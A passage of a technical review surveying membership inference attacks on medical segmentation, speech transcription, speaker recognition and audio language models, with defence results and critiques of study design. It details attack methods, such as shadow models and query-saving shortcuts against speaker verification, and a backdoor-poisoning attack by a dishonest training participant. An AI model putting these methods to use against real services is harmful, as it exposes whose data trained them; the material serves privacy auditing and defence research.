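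These AUCs are very high, but Shafran and colleagues attacked existing models, with training images as members and test images as non-members. If the two sets came from different hospitals or scanners, part of the signal could be a distribution shift. This is easy to check because the correction's linear predictor never uses the target model, so the AUC of its error alone would be a blind baseline.

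Chobola and colleagues conclude that segmentation can be considerably more vulnerable than classification, but they trained no classifiers for comparison. Their street-scene model was trained on 400 images, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers that a loss threshold attacked with about 60% accuracy were trained on tens of thousands. The amount of training data could explain much of the difference, given how much the attack weakened when the liver training set grew from 500 to 900 images.

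A larger output does not always leak more. The polyp model returns one probability for each of 65,536 pixels and the street-scene model returns about 2.5 million numbers, but the stacking attack was 93.3% accurate on the polyp model and 85.1% accurate on the street-scene model. The polyp model was trained on fewer images, which may explain the difference.

None of these studies establishes that segmentation leaks more than classification. A fair test would train the same network on the same images for both tasks.

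### Privacy, segmentation quality and computing cost

Chobola and colleagues compared six defences on the liver models. Besides returning only labels and using DP-SGD, they tested the following:

- Crop training shows the model only a random part of each image at a time.
- Mix-up joins vertical strips from two images, and from their masks, into one training example.
- Adversarial regularisation trains a second network to carry out the stacking attack, and penalises the target when that attack succeeds.
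- Distillation uses a first model to label a separate set of images, then trains the released model only on those.

The table gives the accuracy of two attacks against each defence, with Chobola and colleagues' ratings of what it costs.

| Defence | Stacking attack | Mean-loss attack | Loss of quality | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 80.6% | – | – |
| Labels only | 67.0% | 75.3% | Low | Low |
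| Crop training | 55.3% | 50.3% | High | Low |
| Mix-up | 63.6% | 58.5% | Low | Low |
| Adversarial regularisation | 51.7% | 60.6% | Low | High |
| Distillation | 52.8% | 50.2% | Low | High |
| DP-SGD | 50.2% | 49.9% | High | High |

They find that adversarial regularisation and distillation offer the best balance, though both require training an additional model. Distillation also needs more data, in this case 1,000 further images. Adversarial regularisation protects best against the stacking attack, which was used in its training, and less well against the mean-loss attack. They did not test either defence on street scenes, where crop training reduced all three attacks to between 49.9% and 57.0% and mix-up reduced them to between 70.5% and 77.4%.

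Some of the mean-loss figures probably make the defences look better than they are. The attack's F1 was 0 against DP-SGD, meaning it correctly identified no members, and about 0.01 against crop training and distillation. If a defended model has a higher loss on all images, a threshold from an undefended shadow model will label almost everything a non-member, even if members still have lower losses than non-members. Chobola and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to such differences. An attacker who applied the same defence to the shadow model could set a better threshold.

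*Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Medical Image Segmentation Using Latent Transform Networks* (2026) tests a new system with a membership inference attack and takes an AUC of 0.473 as a sign of strong resistance, but such an average can hide serious risks to individuals. Hellmich (2026) reports that in a *Nature* study of medical AI models, the researchers' attacks failed for a large share of the data but linked some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty.

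### Poisoned training data

In all the attacks above, the attacker only queries a finished model. If several hospitals train a model together, a dishonest participant can also tamper with the training data. Chobola and colleagues tested an attack in which a participant plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen mark. The participant adds a small mark to a few percent of the liver images and deletes the liver from their masks, so the model learns to find no liver when the mark is present. After training, the participant runs ordinary membership inference attacks on unmarked images.

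The poisoning made these attacks less accurate. Stacking was about 85% accurate against a clean model and between 61% and 82% accurate against poisoned ones. The mean-loss attack's accuracy fell from 80.6% to between 65% and 78%. Chobola and colleagues suggest that the backdoor was hard to learn from so few examples, which made training less stable.

The results are too erratic to show that poisoning protects members. When only 1% of images carried a mark and the backdoor failed, the model should have been almost the same as a clean one, yet stacking was 76.1% accurate with one kind of mark and 66.6% with another. The backdoor was also designed to make livers disappear from the output. A participant who chose the poisoned images to expose other people's data might have more success.

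*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) extends backdoor attacks to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model trained on a very large collection of images. A user indicates an object with a prompt, such as a click, and SAM returns the object's outline without naming its class. As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a membership inference attack on SAM, its successors SAM 2 and SAM 3, or the medical version MedSAM.

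An attacker could query SAM with many prompts for one image and compare the outlines with the true masks. But a model trained on so many images probably memorises less about each one. Suitable non-members would also be hard to find, since images collected after the model's release could differ from its training data in ways unrelated to membership.

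## Speech transcription models

A transcription model, or speech recogniser, takes a recording and returns the words spoken in it. Voice assistants, dictation software and captioning services use them. Most services return the transcript without any scores, and it may contain more or fewer words than the speaker said, so an attacker has to align it with the true words before counting mistakes. Segmentation models don't require this step because they label every pixel, which lets an attacker compare the output with the true mask point by point.

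### Transcription errors on a single recording

The usual measure of those mistakes is the word error rate (WER). For the alignment with the fewest errors,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the model replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker actually said.

Suppose a recording contains the ten words "Please call Doctor Amara Novak about the biopsy on Friday". A model trained on it might transcribe it perfectly, for a WER of 0, while one that wasn't might return "Please call Doctor a Mara Novak about the autopsy Friday". The second transcript has two words replaced, one inserted and one missing, so its WER is 4/10, or 40%. A low WER is only weak evidence of membership, because any good model would transcribe "Please call me on Friday" correctly. Correct spelling of a rare name, such as "Amara Novak", is better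 evidence.

In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) tested how well an attacker can tell from a model's output whether a recording was in its training data. They attacked a single neural network that converts audio to text, trained on 480 hours of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. The attacker sees the model's four best transcripts and the likelihood it gives to each, which is slightly more than most services return. The attack mainly uses each transcript's word error rate, the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and the lengths of the true and predicted texts. Length matters because long recordings tend to have more errors whether or not they were in the training data.

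Members and non-members both came from the training portion of LibriSpeech and shared the same speakers, so the attack could not succeed by recognising familiar voices. The target's word error rate (WER) was 8.7% on members and 14.8% on non-members. Shah and colleagues trained a shadow model on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, and used its errors to train a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Precision and recall against the target were both above 60%, about as good as when the attacker knew the target's whole training set. WER was the most useful feature, and the likelihoods added little.

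Shah and colleagues also report that some speakers are much more exposed than others. The attack's precision was above 75% for about 39% of speakers. With strong dropout and a penalty on large parameters to limit overfitting, the attack's overall accuracy fell to 52%, but its precision was still above 75% for 25.3% of speakers. They conclude that such measures are an inadequate defence.

Luck could explain much of this. The test used ten hours of members and ten hours of non-members. Spread evenly over LibriSpeech's roughly 2,300 training speakers, that is about 15 seconds of each per person, or one or two recordings. For a speaker with one member and one non-member recording, an attack that guesses at random labels both correctly a quarter of the time, and so has perfect precision for 25% of speakers. An attack that finds 65% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members would have perfect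 precision for 39%. Both figures are very close to the reported ones. Speakers with high precision did show a larger gap in WER between members and non-members, but selecting speakers on whom a WER-based attack succeeded would produce such a gap anyway. Repeating the test on new recordings of the same people would show whether the difference is real. By the time the defences had reduced the attack to near chance, the model's own WER was too high for it to be much use.

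### Combining a speaker's recordings

Miao and colleagues (2019), in *The Audio Auditor*, had already attacked speakers instead of recordings. Their auditor is meant for a person who wants to know whether a voice service trained on their speech. That person has some recordings of their own and knows what they said in them, but sees only the text the service returns. The method in the published version, *The Audio Auditor* (2021), works as follows:

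1. The auditor trains a shadow recogniser on some speakers and leaves others out.
2. They submit recordings from each speaker and compute five features for each one: the similarity between the true and predicted transcripts, the number of missing characters, the number of extra characters, the length of the audio, and the speaking speed.
3. They summarise each feature over all of a speaker's recordings with statistics such as the average, maximum, minimum and standard deviation.
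4. They train a classifier on these summaries, with one row for each speaker, and apply it to the summary for the person under test.

The third step lets the auditor compare people who submit different numbers of recordings. It also keeps more information than an average alone would. If a model makes no errors on four of a person's recordings and many on a fifth, the average could match that of someone with a few errors on each, but the maximum and standard deviation would differ.

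The 2019 version attacked a recogniser trained on TIMIT, a collection in which 630 people each read ten sentences. With eight recordings per person, the auditor was right up to 90% of the time. TIMIT has only about five hours of speech, so a model trained on it is likely to overfit much more than a commercial one. The 2021 version added LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, and covered end-to-end recognisers and older hybrid systems, which model sounds and word sequences separately. An auditor trained on one architecture also worked on others.

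More recordings of a person help the attack, but with diminishing returns, because someone who speaks clearly tends to do so in all of them. If one recording gives an AUC of 0.84 and the correlation between recordings is 0.5, averaging eight of them raises the AUC only to about 0.91.

Background noise should cause mostly false negatives. It adds transcription errors for everyone, so a member who submits noisy recordings would look more like a non-member and might wrongly conclude that the service had not used their voice. The auditor could reduce this problem by adding similar noise to the recordings used to train the classifier.

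Two of the five features, audio length and speaking speed, carry almost no information about the target model. They may help the classifier estimate how hard a recording is to transcribe, but they could also reflect a difference between the two groups of speakers that existed before training. A classifier that uses only these two features would be a convenient blind baseline.

In the paper's trial on Apple's Siri, the auditor's accuracy was above 80%. The test had six member samples, all from one person, and 52 non-members from LibriSpeech, so calling every sample a non-member would be right about 90% of the time. The main problem is that the two groups also differed in speaker, microphone and kind of speech. In addition, an outsider cannot confirm which recordings Apple trained on. The trial shows that someone can run the audit on a commercial service, but it is very weak evidence that the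 audit gives the right answer.

The paper discusses defences without testing any. A follow-up by Miao, Chen and colleagues, *No-Label User-Level Membership Inference for ASR Model Auditing* (2022), removes the need for a true transcript, which makes the audit easier for someone who has many old recordings but no transcripts of them.

### Measuring loss on clean and noisy audio

An auditor with more access can use the model's loss, which can differ even when the transcript is the same. If the model outputs the word "biopsy" for two recordings, with a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.6 for the other, their losses differ even though their WERs are the same. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, argue that this access is realistic in an audit, where a regulator could require a company to provide it.

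Their target has two training losses, and the attack uses both. The attention loss compares the model's predicted probabilities for each piece of text with the true transcript. The other, CTC loss, deals with the fact that nobody has marked when each sound occurs. The model divides the audio into short frames and gives every frame a probability for each symbol and for a blank. Many sequences of frame labels collapse into the same transcript y, so the loss adds up their probabilities:

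CTC loss = − log Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t),

where π runs over every sequence that collapses into y. As a small example, take two frames and the transcript "a". The first frame gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and the second gives each 0.5. Three sequences produce "a": "a" twice (0.30), "a" then blank (0.30), and blank then "a" (0.20). They add up to 0.80, for a loss of about 0.22.

Teixeira and colleagues also measure the losses on altered copies of the recording. For the Gaussian version, they add random noise at eight levels, from as strong as the speech to 100,000 times weaker. They do this four times per level and record the mean and standard deviation of each loss. For the adversarial version, they choose the noise that raises the loss most. With the settings they used, this amounts to

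altered audio = x + ε · sign(g),

where x is the recording, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio, and ε is the size of the change. They repeat this for 16 values of ε. Gaussian noise requires only the model's raw outputs, but computing g requires access to its parameters.

The change in loss can help because training tends to make the model confident on members, and a confident prediction is harder to disturb. For losses of this kind, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the probability of the correct symbol and 1. With a probability of 0.99 the gap is 0.01, and with 0.8 it is 0.2, so the same small change in the audio will usually affect the second loss much more. For weak noise with standard deviation σ,

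mean loss on noisy copies ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · c,

spread of those losses ≈ σ · ‖g‖,

where c is the total curvature of the loss around the recording. The mean therefore measures how sharply the loss bends, and the spread measures how steep it is.

In an invented example, mild noise might raise a member's loss from 0.05 to 0.08 and a typical non-member's from 0.30 to 0.60, but the non-member's higher starting loss is already enough to tell them apart. Noise is more useful for an easy non-member, whose loss also starts at 0.05 but rises to 0.20.

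### Recordings and speakers

Teixeira and colleagues trained the target model on 300 hours of LibriSpeech and ran two tests. The sample-level test checked whether individual recordings were in the training set, and members and non-members were recordings of the same speakers. In the speaker-level test, members were people whose other recordings were in the training set. None of the recordings in this test were in the training set, so the attack had to detect whether the model had been trained on the speaker's voice. It judged each recording separately, without combining several from one speaker.

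The table compares these features with a set based on transcription errors and the model's confidence. In the first five rows, the auditor trains the attack classifier on known members of the target's training data, which gives an upper bound. The other rows use a shadow model trained on a different 80 hours of LibriSpeech. The last three shadow models are conformers, while the target is a transformer.

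| Shadow and features | Recording, AUC | Recording, TPR at 1% FPR | Speaker, AUC | Speaker, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself, errors | 0.760 | 4.6% | 0.830 | 11.8% |
| Target itself, loss | 0.933 | 24.2% | 0.821 | 9.2% |
| Target itself, loss + Gaussian | 0.928 | 15.2% | 0.848 | 13.4% |
| Target itself, loss + adversarial | 0.942 | 22.5% | 0.806 | 14.6% |
| Target itself, loss + both | 0.939 | 17.9% | 0.835 | 14.9% |
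| Transformer, errors | 0.773 | 5.6% | 0.828 | 8.5% |
| Transformer, loss | 0.923 | 0.0% | 0.815 | 6.2% |
| Transformer, loss + both | 0.930 | 12.8% | 0.842 | 7.9% |
| Conformer, errors | 0.677 | 2.6% | 0.748 | 6.6% |
| Conformer, loss | 0.804 | 0.0% | 0.786 | 1.6% |
| Conformer, loss + both | 0.813 | 6.0% | 0.650 | 5.7% |

For individual recordings, nearly all the improvement comes from the loss on the original audio. The altered copies add at most 0.01 to the AUC, probably because how much the loss changes when the audio is altered depends heavily on the model's confidence, which the loss already reflects. The altered copies help more when the shadow model is a conformer. In that case, using the loss alone gave only 57.0% accuracy despite an AUC of 0.804, which suggests that the two architectures have losses on different scales and that the threshold did not carry over. Adding the altered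 copies raised accuracy to 69.8%.

For speaker-level inference, the loss gives a slightly lower AUC than transcription errors when the shadow model shares the target's architecture, and a slightly higher one (0.786 against 0.748) when the shadow is a conformer. The altered copies add little in the first case and make the attack worse in the second. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that training reduces the loss on particular recordings and has no objective specific to speakers. Learning a person's accent should still help the model transcribe other things that person says. With street scenes, familiarity with a city was a possible confound because the attack was supposed to identify photographs. The speaker-level attack is meant to detect familiarity with a voice, although that familiarity could also improve transcription of a non-member with a similar accent.

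The low-FPR figures are rough because each test set had 1,000 recordings, only half of them non-members. An FPR of 1% therefore means that five non-members were labeled as members. The two zeros may come from tied scores, since the random forest averages only 100 trees. If more than five non-members tied for the highest score, no threshold could identify any members without exceeding 1% FPR. Even the attack using the transformer shadow model, at 12.8%, would give weak evidence of membership if few of the recordings an auditor checked were members.

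An extended version, *Exploring features for membership inference in ASR model auditing* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusions. Neodyme's *Did You Train on My Voice?*, a summary by one of the researchers, adds that longer recordings are easier to identify. The target models are small by commercial standards. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio, and a model probably memorises less of each recording in a set that large.

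Teixeira and colleagues did not test any defences. They point out that differential privacy would protect speakers from attackers but would also prevent speakers from finding out whether a company had used their recordings without permission.

### Telling memorisation from good transcription

A large recogniser may transcribe members and non-members equally well, which leaves errors with little to reveal. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, demonstrated this at Google with canaries, artificial examples that researchers insert into training to see whether the model memorises them. Each canary was a synthetic voice reading seven random words. They compared its character error rate with those of 20,000 similar recordings outside the training set and computed

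exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank of the canary),

where rank 1 is the most accurate. The maximum is about 14.3, and a canary with no advantage averages about 1.4.

At normal speed, exposure stayed low even for canaries that appeared 16 times in the training data, because the models could transcribe such speech without having trained on it. Wang and colleagues then sped the canaries up fourfold. Models that had never trained on speech this fast got almost every character wrong, so only memorisation could explain a good transcript. In a model with 600 million parameters, fast canaries repeated 16 times almost always reached the maximum exposure. In a follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024), fast canaries that appeared only once had an average exposure of 4.8, which corresponds to a rank in the top 4%.

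These experiments show that large speech recognisers can memorise a single recording, but they used speech at four times normal speed, so they provide little evidence of how exposed an ordinary recording is. The people most at risk may be those whose speech is unlike most of the training data, for example because of a speech disorder, though these studies did not test that.

Wang and colleagues also tested gradient clipping without the noise that DP-SGD adds, because noise tends to make large recognisers much less accurate. Clipping each example's gradient reduced exposure to about 1, even for canaries repeated 16 times, but it raised the 600-million-parameter model's WER from 4.00% to 4.09% and cut training speed by 53%. Clipping the average gradient of the four examples on each processor core barely affected speed and lowered the WER to 3.87%, but it protected often-repeated canaries less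 well. Neither method provides a formal privacy guarantee, and neither study tested the clipped models against an attack like Teixeira and colleagues'.

### Recognisers built on language models

Some newer recognisers pass the audio to a large language model, which writes the transcript. The language model may have already seen the words as text, without any audio, which adds a second source of membership signals. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng et al., 2025) found that a substantial part of the test sentences in LibriSpeech and Common Voice, another public speech collection, appear in text used to train language models. Recognisers built on models that had seen the sentences made only slightly fewer errors, but gave the correct transcripts noticeably higher probabilities. An attack based on loss could therefore mistake a sentence the language model saw as text for a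 recording used in training. An attack based on WER would be less affected.

Adding noise to the audio gives a rough idea of how much of the membership signal comes from the text. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) attacked audio language models using the exact questions and answers from their training. Noise as strong as the speech lowered the AUC from about 0.82 to 0.58, so most of the signal depended on the audio, and the rest may reflect memorised text. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives another reason that official test sets make poor non-members: the official splits of speech datasets differ even before a model is trained on them.

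Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, measured memorisation in LLM-based speech recognisers and developed a way to remove chosen examples after training, so that a company asked to delete someone's data need not retrain the model. A membership test could check such a deletion, but it would have to separate the voice from the words. An auditor could have a second person read the same sentences. If the model's loss is just as low for the new voice, the low loss probably comes from the text, so it is not evidence that the model was trained on the first person's recording.

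## Speaker recognition and speech representation models

A speaker recognition system identifies who is speaking, regardless of what they say. Banks use such systems to verify callers, and voice assistants use them to personalise answers. The systems return no transcript, so an attacker cannot count transcription errors and has to look for signs of the training data in how the system represents a voice.

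### From a voice to a vector

Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*, describe three phases. In training, a neural network learns to convert a recording into an embedding, a vector that should be similar for two recordings of one person and different for recordings of two people. In enrolment, a customer supplies a few recordings and the system stores the average of their embeddings as a template. In recognition, the system compares the embedding of a new recording with the template, typically by cosine similarity,

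cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.6, a caller who scores 0.8 is accepted.

The enrolled customers are usually not the people whose voices trained the network. Developers train some networks to classify the training speakers, with one output for each, then remove the output layer. Without that layer, the attacker cannot use a loss threshold or LiRA, as with ranked lists of recommendations. Speaker classification is different because, as *CBW* (2025) points out, its possible labels are fixed before training.

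### An early attack on speaker classifiers

In *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019) used the standard shadow-model method to attack classifiers, which were the easier target. Their target model assigned each three-second clip to one of a fixed list of speakers, and the attack network used the model's three highest probabilities. The attack had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 90.8% on LibriSpeech, and 78.3% and 90.7% on VOiCES, a collection of speech recorded at a distance in noisy, echoing rooms.

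The paper does not make clear whether the non-members were other clips of the training speakers or clips of different people. If they were different people, the classifier had no correct label for them, and its low confidence would show only that it had not been trained to recognize their voices.

Lomnitz and colleagues then tested four defences. The first two were adversarial regularisation and distillation, which Chobola and colleagues later tried on segmentation models. The third returns a ranking of speakers without probabilities. The fourth, a "model key", gives random answers unless the user adds a certain kind of noise to the recording. The table shows the strongest setting of each.

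| Defence | LibriSpeech, attack accuracy | LibriSpeech, recall | VOiCES, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 63.4% | 30.0% | not tested |
| Ranking only | 49.8% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Distillation | 52.8% | 99.6% | 51.3% |
| Model key | 50.3% | 83.7% | 50.0% |

Lomnitz and colleagues conclude that defences can reduce the attack to chance, but they do not report testing an attacker who adapted to the defences. The recall figures suggest that this omission matters. The attack network identified no members against the ranking defence and classified almost everyone as a member against distillation. Both results suggest that the network was receiving outputs unlike those it was trained on, and training it on a shadow model with the same defence might correct this.

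A simpler attack would probably have done better than chance. The undefended VOiCES classifier was right on 98.6% of training clips and 77.8% of test clips, and returning only a ranking does not change these figures. Yeom and colleagues' rule is to guess "member" whenever the classifier is right. It would therefore succeed about 60% of the time, if the attacker knows the speaker and the non-members are test clips. Against the distilled VOiCES classifier, the same rule would reach about 57%, compared with the reported 51.3%.

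Adversarial regularisation did not reduce the attack to chance even in the original test. The attack still found 30% of members, and its precision of 93.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of non-members. The defence also lowered the classifier's test accuracy from 95.0% to 80.4%. With the model key, any legitimate user who knows how to add the noise could also run the attack.

### Testing the speaker instead of the clip

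People who want to know whether a company trained on their voice probably don't have the recordings it used. They may have voice messages on their phone, while the company collected an interview or a video call. Chen and colleagues therefore define membership by speaker rather than by recording. Given some recordings of a speaker, the attack should answer "member" if the target model trained on any recording of that speaker, even if it trained on none of the ones given. Teixeira and colleagues also define membership by speaker in their test of transcription models.

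The SLMIA-SR attack exploits how speaker recognition networks are trained. The network learns to pull each training speaker's recordings together and push different speakers apart, and it should do both better for speakers in its training data. As an invented example, three recordings of a training speaker might have pairwise similarities of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.85, averaging 0.84, while three from a speaker outside the training data have 0.80, 0.58 and 0.71, averaging 0.70. The lowest similarity and the spread also differ, which provides some extra evidence of membership.

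SLMIA-SR computes 103 such features. Twenty-one measure how similar the speaker's recordings are to each other and to their average. The other 82 measure the speaker's distance from "imposters", other people whose recordings the attacker supplies, using single recordings or averages for both the speaker and the imposters. The attack summarises each set of comparisons by its mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum. A small neural network, trained on a shadow system with known speakers, then uses the features to decide whether the speaker was in the training data.

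The attacker does not know what share r of their recordings the target trained on. The features look different at r = 0 and r = 1, so a network trained on only one case does poorly on the other. Chen and colleagues train the network on both cases and label the speaker a member in both. This slightly lowers accuracy at the two extremes and improves it in between.

### Few recordings and limited queries

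With few recordings, the averages and spreads are imprecise. SLMIA-SR cuts each recording into overlapping 3.2-second pieces, much as training often does, and treats each piece as a separate recording. In one test with ten recordings, this raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 12% to 25%. Chen and colleagues also train a separate attack network for each number of recordings, up to a limit.

A regulator might see the embeddings, but an ordinary customer sees only scores. Each score is the similarity between two recordings, so the customer can still compute the features by enrolling one recording and testing another against it, but this takes many queries. With ten recordings of the target speaker and ten from each of 20 imposters, comparing every pair across the two groups takes 2,010 queries.

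Two shortcuts reduce the number of queries. The attacker can join a speaker's recordings end to end and enrol the result, whose embedding is very close to the average of the separate recordings' embeddings. On a system that accepts several enrolled speakers, the attacker can also enrol many at once and get all their scores from one query. All 103 features then require 241 queries, by Chen and colleagues' formula. In tests on individual groups of features, the shortcuts had little effect on accuracy.

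### Results against adapted attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked five systems trained on each of three datasets: VoxCeleb-2 (1,222 training speakers), LibriSpeech (521) and KeSpeech (1,222 Mandarin speakers). Non-members were other speakers from the same dataset. For comparison, they adapted attacks on other embedding models. EncoderMI was originally a record-level attack that compared altered copies of a single example, but their version compares a speaker's recordings. FaceAuditor, designed for face recognition, was already a user-level attack.

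The table covers tests with ten recordings per speaker, none of them from the target model's training data. Figures in brackets are for the best adapted attack. Each system is named after its network design and training loss.

| Target system | VoxCeleb-2, AUC | LibriSpeech, AUC | KeSpeech, AUC | VoxCeleb-2, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-GE2E | 0.861 (0.720) | 0.994 (0.932) | 0.885 (0.773) | 7.2% (2.0%) |
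| TDNN-CE | 0.920 (0.866) | 0.856 (0.772) | 0.733 (0.681) | 23.6% (20.1%) |
| Raw-AAM | 0.774 (0.732) | 0.827 (0.708) | 0.701 (0.658) | 3.8% (3.5%) |
| Res-AP | 0.841 (0.794) | 0.982 (0.961) | 0.782 (0.750) | 13.6% (4.9%) |
| VGG-GE2E | 0.776 (0.756) | 0.980 (0.890) | 0.686 (0.634) | 6.3% (2.1%) |

SLMIA-SR always has the higher AUC, but its lead at a low FPR is sometimes small. The low-FPR figures are also rough, because 0.1% of 1,222 non-members is about one speaker. If 1% of the speakers an auditor tested were members, precision on VoxCeleb-2 would be between 28% and 70%, depending on the system.

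These systems had overfitted heavily. Their equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal) was below 0.4% on LibriSpeech training recordings but between 2.4% and 8.1% on new speakers. Four of the five systems leaked more membership information when trained on LibriSpeech than on VoxCeleb-2, which Chen and colleagues attribute to LibriSpeech having fewer speakers.

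Research on faces supports that explanation and suggests that large commercial systems leak less. Face recognition models learn embeddings in much the same way as speaker recognition models. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognition models for *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*. With 1,000 people in the training data, the best single measure of how tightly a person's photographs cluster had an AUC of at least 0.99. With 100,000 people, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.73, although those models recognised faces better. Combining four measures raised the AUC to between 0.68 and 0.80, so the larger models still leaked some membership information. Nobody appears to have run an equally large experiment on voices.

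Chen and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure service, whose training data are secret. They treated the English speakers of VoxCeleb-2 as members and the Mandarin speakers of KeSpeech as non-members, and obtained an AUC of 0.85. This result provides almost no evidence about membership, because any program that recognises English could separate the two groups without querying Azure. A system built for English may also represent English voices more consistently, whether or not it was trained on them.

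DP-SGD stopped the attack but made speaker recognition much less accurate. In a TDNN-CE system, training with ε = 398 reduced attack accuracy from 90.6% to 52.1% but raised the equal error rate from 6.6% to 17.3%. With ε = 3.87, the equal error rate was 28.0%. The ε = 3.87 guarantee covers single recordings, and the average speaker contributed about 95, so in the worst case that speaker's ε would be around 370.

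A less demanding defence is to return only "accept" or "reject". This blocks SLMIA-SR in its original form, but an attacker might get around this by measuring how much a recording must change to alter the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest this attack but do not test it.

### Speech models trained without labels

Self-supervised speech models learn from audio without transcripts or speaker labels. The widely used HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 return a vector for each short frame of a recording, and developers use these vectors to build transcription or speaker recognition systems. An attacker has only the vectors and no correct output to compare them with.

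Tseng, Kao and Lee (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*, built two scores from them. For a single recording, the score is the average cosine distance between its frames, and a high score suggests membership. For a speaker with n recordings, they average each recording's frames into one vector Hᵢ and compute

speaker score = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ),

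the average similarity over all pairs. An improved version replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. The attacker has no known members, so they take recordings from outside the training data, label the highest-scoring ones "seen" and the lowest-scoring ones "unseen", and train the network on those invented labels.

For single recordings, the improved attack had an AUC of 0.936 against HuBERT, 0.925 against wav2vec 2.0, 0.920 against TERA and 0.827 against CPC. At the speaker level, all four AUCs were above 0.999, although the attacker had labelled only one speaker "seen" and one "unseen".

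Such a result from two speakers, neither of them a member, suggests the groups were very easy to separate. The members came from a training portion of LibriSpeech and the non-members from its official development and test sets. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* later separated LibriSpeech's official training and test recordings with an AUC of 0.998 using only acoustic features, without querying any model. Tseng and colleagues also tried non-members from VCTK, a different speech collection, and took the similar results as a sign that their choice of data did not matter. But using a different collection introduces its own distribution shift.

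Their test of a defence suggests the same thing. They trained TERA on audio played backwards and attacked it with normal audio. The speaker-level AUC was 0.9997, compared with 0.9952 for a normally trained model, and they concluded that reversal does not protect speakers. Reversal preserves a voice's pitch and timbre, so the model may have recognised the speakers. But it also preserves background noise and microphone effects, so a distribution shift would remain. Running the attack on a speech model never trained on LibriSpeech would help to tell these explanations apart.

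### What success with unseen clips establishes

Tseng and colleagues also tested training speakers with clips from the training data, so part of their speaker-level signal could come from the model memorizing those clips. Chen and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their attack on LSTM-GE2E with VoxCeleb-2, using only pairwise similarities, had an AUC of 0.961 when the target had trained on all of the attacker's clips and 0.759 when it had trained on none. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR fell from 37.2% to 6.5%.

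Success with unseen clips is therefore better evidence that a system has learned something about the person, but it doesn't show which recording the company used or where that recording came from. The system might also have learned the recording conditions. VoxCeleb-2 consists of clips cut from online videos, and Chen and colleagues split each training speaker's clips in half without saying whether they kept clips from the same video together. An unseen clip could therefore have been recorded in the same room and with the same microphone as a training clip. Holding back whole videos from training would show how well the attack works for someone who has only unrelated recordings of themselves.

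Text-to-speech models, which read a text aloud in the voice of a short reference recording, provide evidence that models memorize voices and clips separately. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models fine-tuned on small groups of speakers. Their speaker-level attack used a speaker recognition network to compare the generated voice with the real one. Their record-level attack had the model read a recording's own transcript and compared the output with the original, moment by moment. Against CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, the speaker-level attack reached an AUC of 0.980 and the record-level attack 0.896.

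The record-level attack still worked when all non-members were other recordings of the training speakers, so it detected more than whether a speaker was in the training data. The speaker-level result is less clear, because Cai and colleagues drew members' clips at random from the training speakers and do not report excluding clips used in training.

They also fine-tuned the two parts of CosyVoice2 separately. Fine-tuning only the acoustic decoder, which produces the sound, left the speaker-level attack almost perfect but lowered the record-level AUC to 0.685. Fine-tuning only the language model, which generates the speech as a sequence of codes, lowered the speaker-level AUC to 0.728 and gave a record-level AUC of 0.818. Freezing the decoder during fine-tuning might therefore help hide whose voices were in the data, but would do much less to hide particular recordings.

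## Audio language models

An audio language model takes a recording and a written instruction, and answers in text. The instruction might be to transcribe the recording, describe its sounds, or explain why the speaker seems annoyed. Because the answer may contain few of the words spoken, an attacker cannot always use transcription errors as a membership signal.

Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Flamingo 3*, describe a typical model of this kind, which has three main parts:

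- An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, 25 for each second. Its training started from the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper.
- An adaptor converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words.
- A language model, here Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, reads the converted vectors together with the instruction and writes the answer.

A 30-second clip therefore reaches the language model as 750 vectors.

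Developers train audio language models on triples of a recording, a question and an answer. Membership inference can test whether the training data included the whole triple or just the recording. A podcaster who wants to know whether a company trained on an episode has the recording, but doesn't know which questions the company's staff wrote about it.

### Eight datasets and three blind baselines

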